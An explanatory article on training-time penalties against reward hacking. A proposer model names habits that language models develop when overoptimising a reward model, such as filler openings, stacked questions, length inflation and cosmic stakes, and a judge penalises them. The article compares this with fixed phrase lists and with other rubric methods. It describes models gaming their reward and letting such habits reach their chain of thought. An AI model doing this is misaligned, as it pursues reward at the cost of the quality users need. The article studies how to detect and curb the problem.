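1. Every five training steps, the software sends 32 recent rollouts to a large language model, the *proposer*, along with their scores and the list of active penalties. The rollouts come from 16 prompts, two from each.
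2. The proposer looks for flaws in rollouts that scored above their group's average, since training is about to reinforce those. It gives each flaw a name and a short description, and cites the rollouts that show it.
3. The software accepts a proposal only if the evidence comes from at least two prompts. A second language-model check rejects any proposal that an active penalty already covers. Each round adds at most one penalty.
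4. A smaller judge model reads every rollout and answers yes or no for each active penalty. Each yes costs 0.5.
5. The software drops a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it. If the habit returns, the proposer can introduce the penalty again.

Proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them. The judge does add computation, because it reads every rollout.

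The penalty is thus pass-or-fail for each habit and graded across habits. In a version with conversations of up to four replies, opening all four with the same filler received the same penalty as opening one that way. Some descriptions also contain a threshold, such as one that applies when a counsellor spends three or more sentences restating what the client said, so a two-sentence restatement is not penalized.

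### Two hundred steps of counselling and stories

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on each task for 200 steps, with and without the penalties. The counselling reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. To measure quality separately, they used MindEval, which rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Training | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
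|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. Stopping that training at its best checkpoint would have recovered about two thirds of the late difference in counselling and 60% of it in stories, but a developer would need a good benchmark to identify that checkpoint. The proposer model was also the benchmark judge. When two other models rated the same counselling sessions, the late differences were 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 in the table.

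The proposer found 20 counselling habits and 15 story habits over the 200 steps. How often a habit occurred after its penalty took effect depended on how common it had been. Three of the most common counselling habits (telling clients that they had reached an insight, asking several questions at once and opening with filler) fell to low rates but persisted to the end, so their penalties stayed active. Five less common habits, including putting dashes between nearly every clause, were found after step 150 and disappeared within a few steps.

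At first, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose as fast as it did without penalties. It stopped rising only when a penalty covering such openings took effect.

After training, Baldo and colleagues tested both counselling models on 1,000 new conversations, using all 20 descriptions. Over 90% of replies from the model trained on the reward model alone showed at least one habit. Those replies averaged more than four habits each, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties. This comparison is biased towards the penalised model because it was trained against the same descriptions and judge. The benchmarks are better evidence that its replies improved.

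Without penalties, habits also appeared in the chain of thought, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, where the prompts came from an online forum, the share of reasoning that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies to its roughly 30,000 training examples. Each pair contained a highly rated reply that triggered no penalty and another reply that triggered at least one. Training on the new reward model alone still raised the reward model's score while the benchmark score eventually fell. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

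When the new reward model was combined with penalties, the proposer found 15 habits. The paper describes these as mostly different from the earlier ones, but about six closely resemble habits from the original run, and one, "Stacked multi-part questions", has the same name in both. The extra examples therefore did not fully remove even the preferences they targeted.

### What returning penalties show

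Only one of the 35 penalties was introduced twice under the same name. The proposer added "Excessive length inflation" to the story run at step 25 and again at step 45. One possible explanation is that the stories got shorter, the penalty lapsed, and long stories then earned more reward again. We would expect this if a penalty suppresses a habit without removing its cause.

A badly worded penalty could have had the same effect. The description from step 25 describes lower-scoring stories in the same group as more focused, but the judge is given only one story at a time, so it cannot check this. The judge may have stopped answering yes while the stories were still too long. The version from step 45 leaves out the comparison and describes a story of more than 2,500 words that continues through repeated epilogues.

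Other habits came back, and the proposer penalized them again under new names. It wrote penalties for unrequested explanations of psychology or technique at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. Either the earlier penalties had lapsed, or the check for duplicates missed the rewordings. Duplicates can make the penalty for one habit much larger than the designer chose. If all five were active at once, a response could lose up to 2.5 points instead of 0.5 for a single explanation of a breathing exercise.

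A dropped penalty also doesn't mean that the habit is gone. Each training batch contains 512 rollouts. If a habit occurs independently in 0.1% of rollouts, about 60% of batches don't contain it. Keeping a penalty for some time after its last use would reduce this problem, but it would also make the judge's list longer.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for models that write research reports. During training, a language model adds criteria, including negative ones for tricks such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. The software drops any added criterion on which all answers to a question score the same, and keeps those whose scores vary most. This saves computation, but it removes the penalty for a habit when every answer shows it as well as when none does.

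Dynalize keeps the penalty in that case. The penalty has no effect while all 16 rollouts in a group show the habit. When one rollout doesn't, the penalty raises that rollout's advantage by about 0.47 and lowers each of the others' by 0.03.

### A fixed list or a judge that keeps looking

A fixed list is easier to inspect than a judge's changing descriptions, and a word search can apply it consistently. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built lists of up to 8,000 words and phrases by comparing a model's stories with human writing. One model used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. To remove such phrases, the researchers trained the model only at the points where a listed phrase would begin, making several alternatives more likely there, rather than penalising whole stories.

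With the longest list, this reduced the listed phrases by 83%, and writing quality barely changed, from 67.8 to 67.5. A standard method for training on preferred and rejected examples achieved a similar reduction, 81%, but lowered quality to 54.6, so how a model learns from a list can matter as much as what the list contains.

Fixed lists of verbal habits go out of date. Druck compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models. Eleven well-known signs of AI writing had weakened by 21% to 50% across model families, but new ones had replaced them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shared only 45% of their overused expressions. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

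A judge can also describe a habit that no word list would capture. One story penalty, from step 40, applies when a story raises its stakes to a cosmic scale that the prompt doesn't call for, so replacing "galactic" with "interstellar" would not avoid it. None of the story penalties mentions "galactic" itself. Another penalty covers villains who adopt the hero's views after one short speech.

But the proposer receives only 32 rollouts at a time. A name that appears in one story out of 50 could be thousands of times too frequent and still rarely appear twice in that sample. A frequency count over 2,000 stories would find it easily. The two methods can work together, using the count to detect overused words and the judge to detect patterns that take many forms.

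Developers can also write a fixed list of descriptions for a judge to apply. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), *RIFL* adds a set of negative criteria for known faults, which someone first has to write. Dynalize writes criteria automatically, but only after a fault appears. *RubricArmor* (2026) attributes this limitation to all criteria that change during training, and proposes simulating, before training begins, how a model might exploit the criteria.

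### Words that belong in the answer

When OpenAI looked for other creatures in its training data, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word search cannot distinguish a stray metaphor from an answer about pond life. Filtering out every example containing the word would remove useful material, and penalising it would discourage the model from answering such questions plainly.

Under GRPO, a count penalty can do more harm than a pass-or-fail one when a good answer needs the penalised word. Suppose the word is "frog", a user asks how to look after one, and four equally good answers use the word 4, 6, 8 and 10 times. A pass-or-fail penalty lowers all four rewards by the same amount, so it doesn't change their advantages. A count penalty of 0.1 per use gives them advantages of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 before any division by the standard deviation. Training would favour answers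 that avoid naming the animal.

OpenAI's instruction for Codex makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. A judge model could apply the same exception during training if it can read the prompt as well as the answer.

Paech and colleagues also tested a method that acts while the model writes and needs no judge. When a listed word appears, the software goes back and lowers that word's probability, but allows the word if no good alternative remains. In an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might start with a probability of 99% and the next candidate with 0.05%. If the software divides the first figure by 100, "tapestry" is still about 20 times as likely as the alternative, so the model still writes it. In ordinary stories, a stronger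 setting removed about 90% of listed phrases but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them. The researchers warn that lists can suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and recommend that people review the lists before use.

Baldo and colleagues told their proposer to write descriptions narrow enough that a normal good reply would not trigger them. The penalty on dashes, for example, applies only when they separate nearly every clause, and the trained model's sample replies still contain single dashes. Other cases are harder to judge, such as explanations of why sleep affects mood. A client may benefit from them, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have valued them. Language models both wrote the penalties and rated the finished counsellors.

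The researchers acknowledge that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless and that the problem is most replies doing it. But their judge evaluates one reply at a time, so the penalty, when active, applies to every such opening. A limit on the share of replies that open this way, like the limit on robots' average contacts with hazards, would match the problem better.
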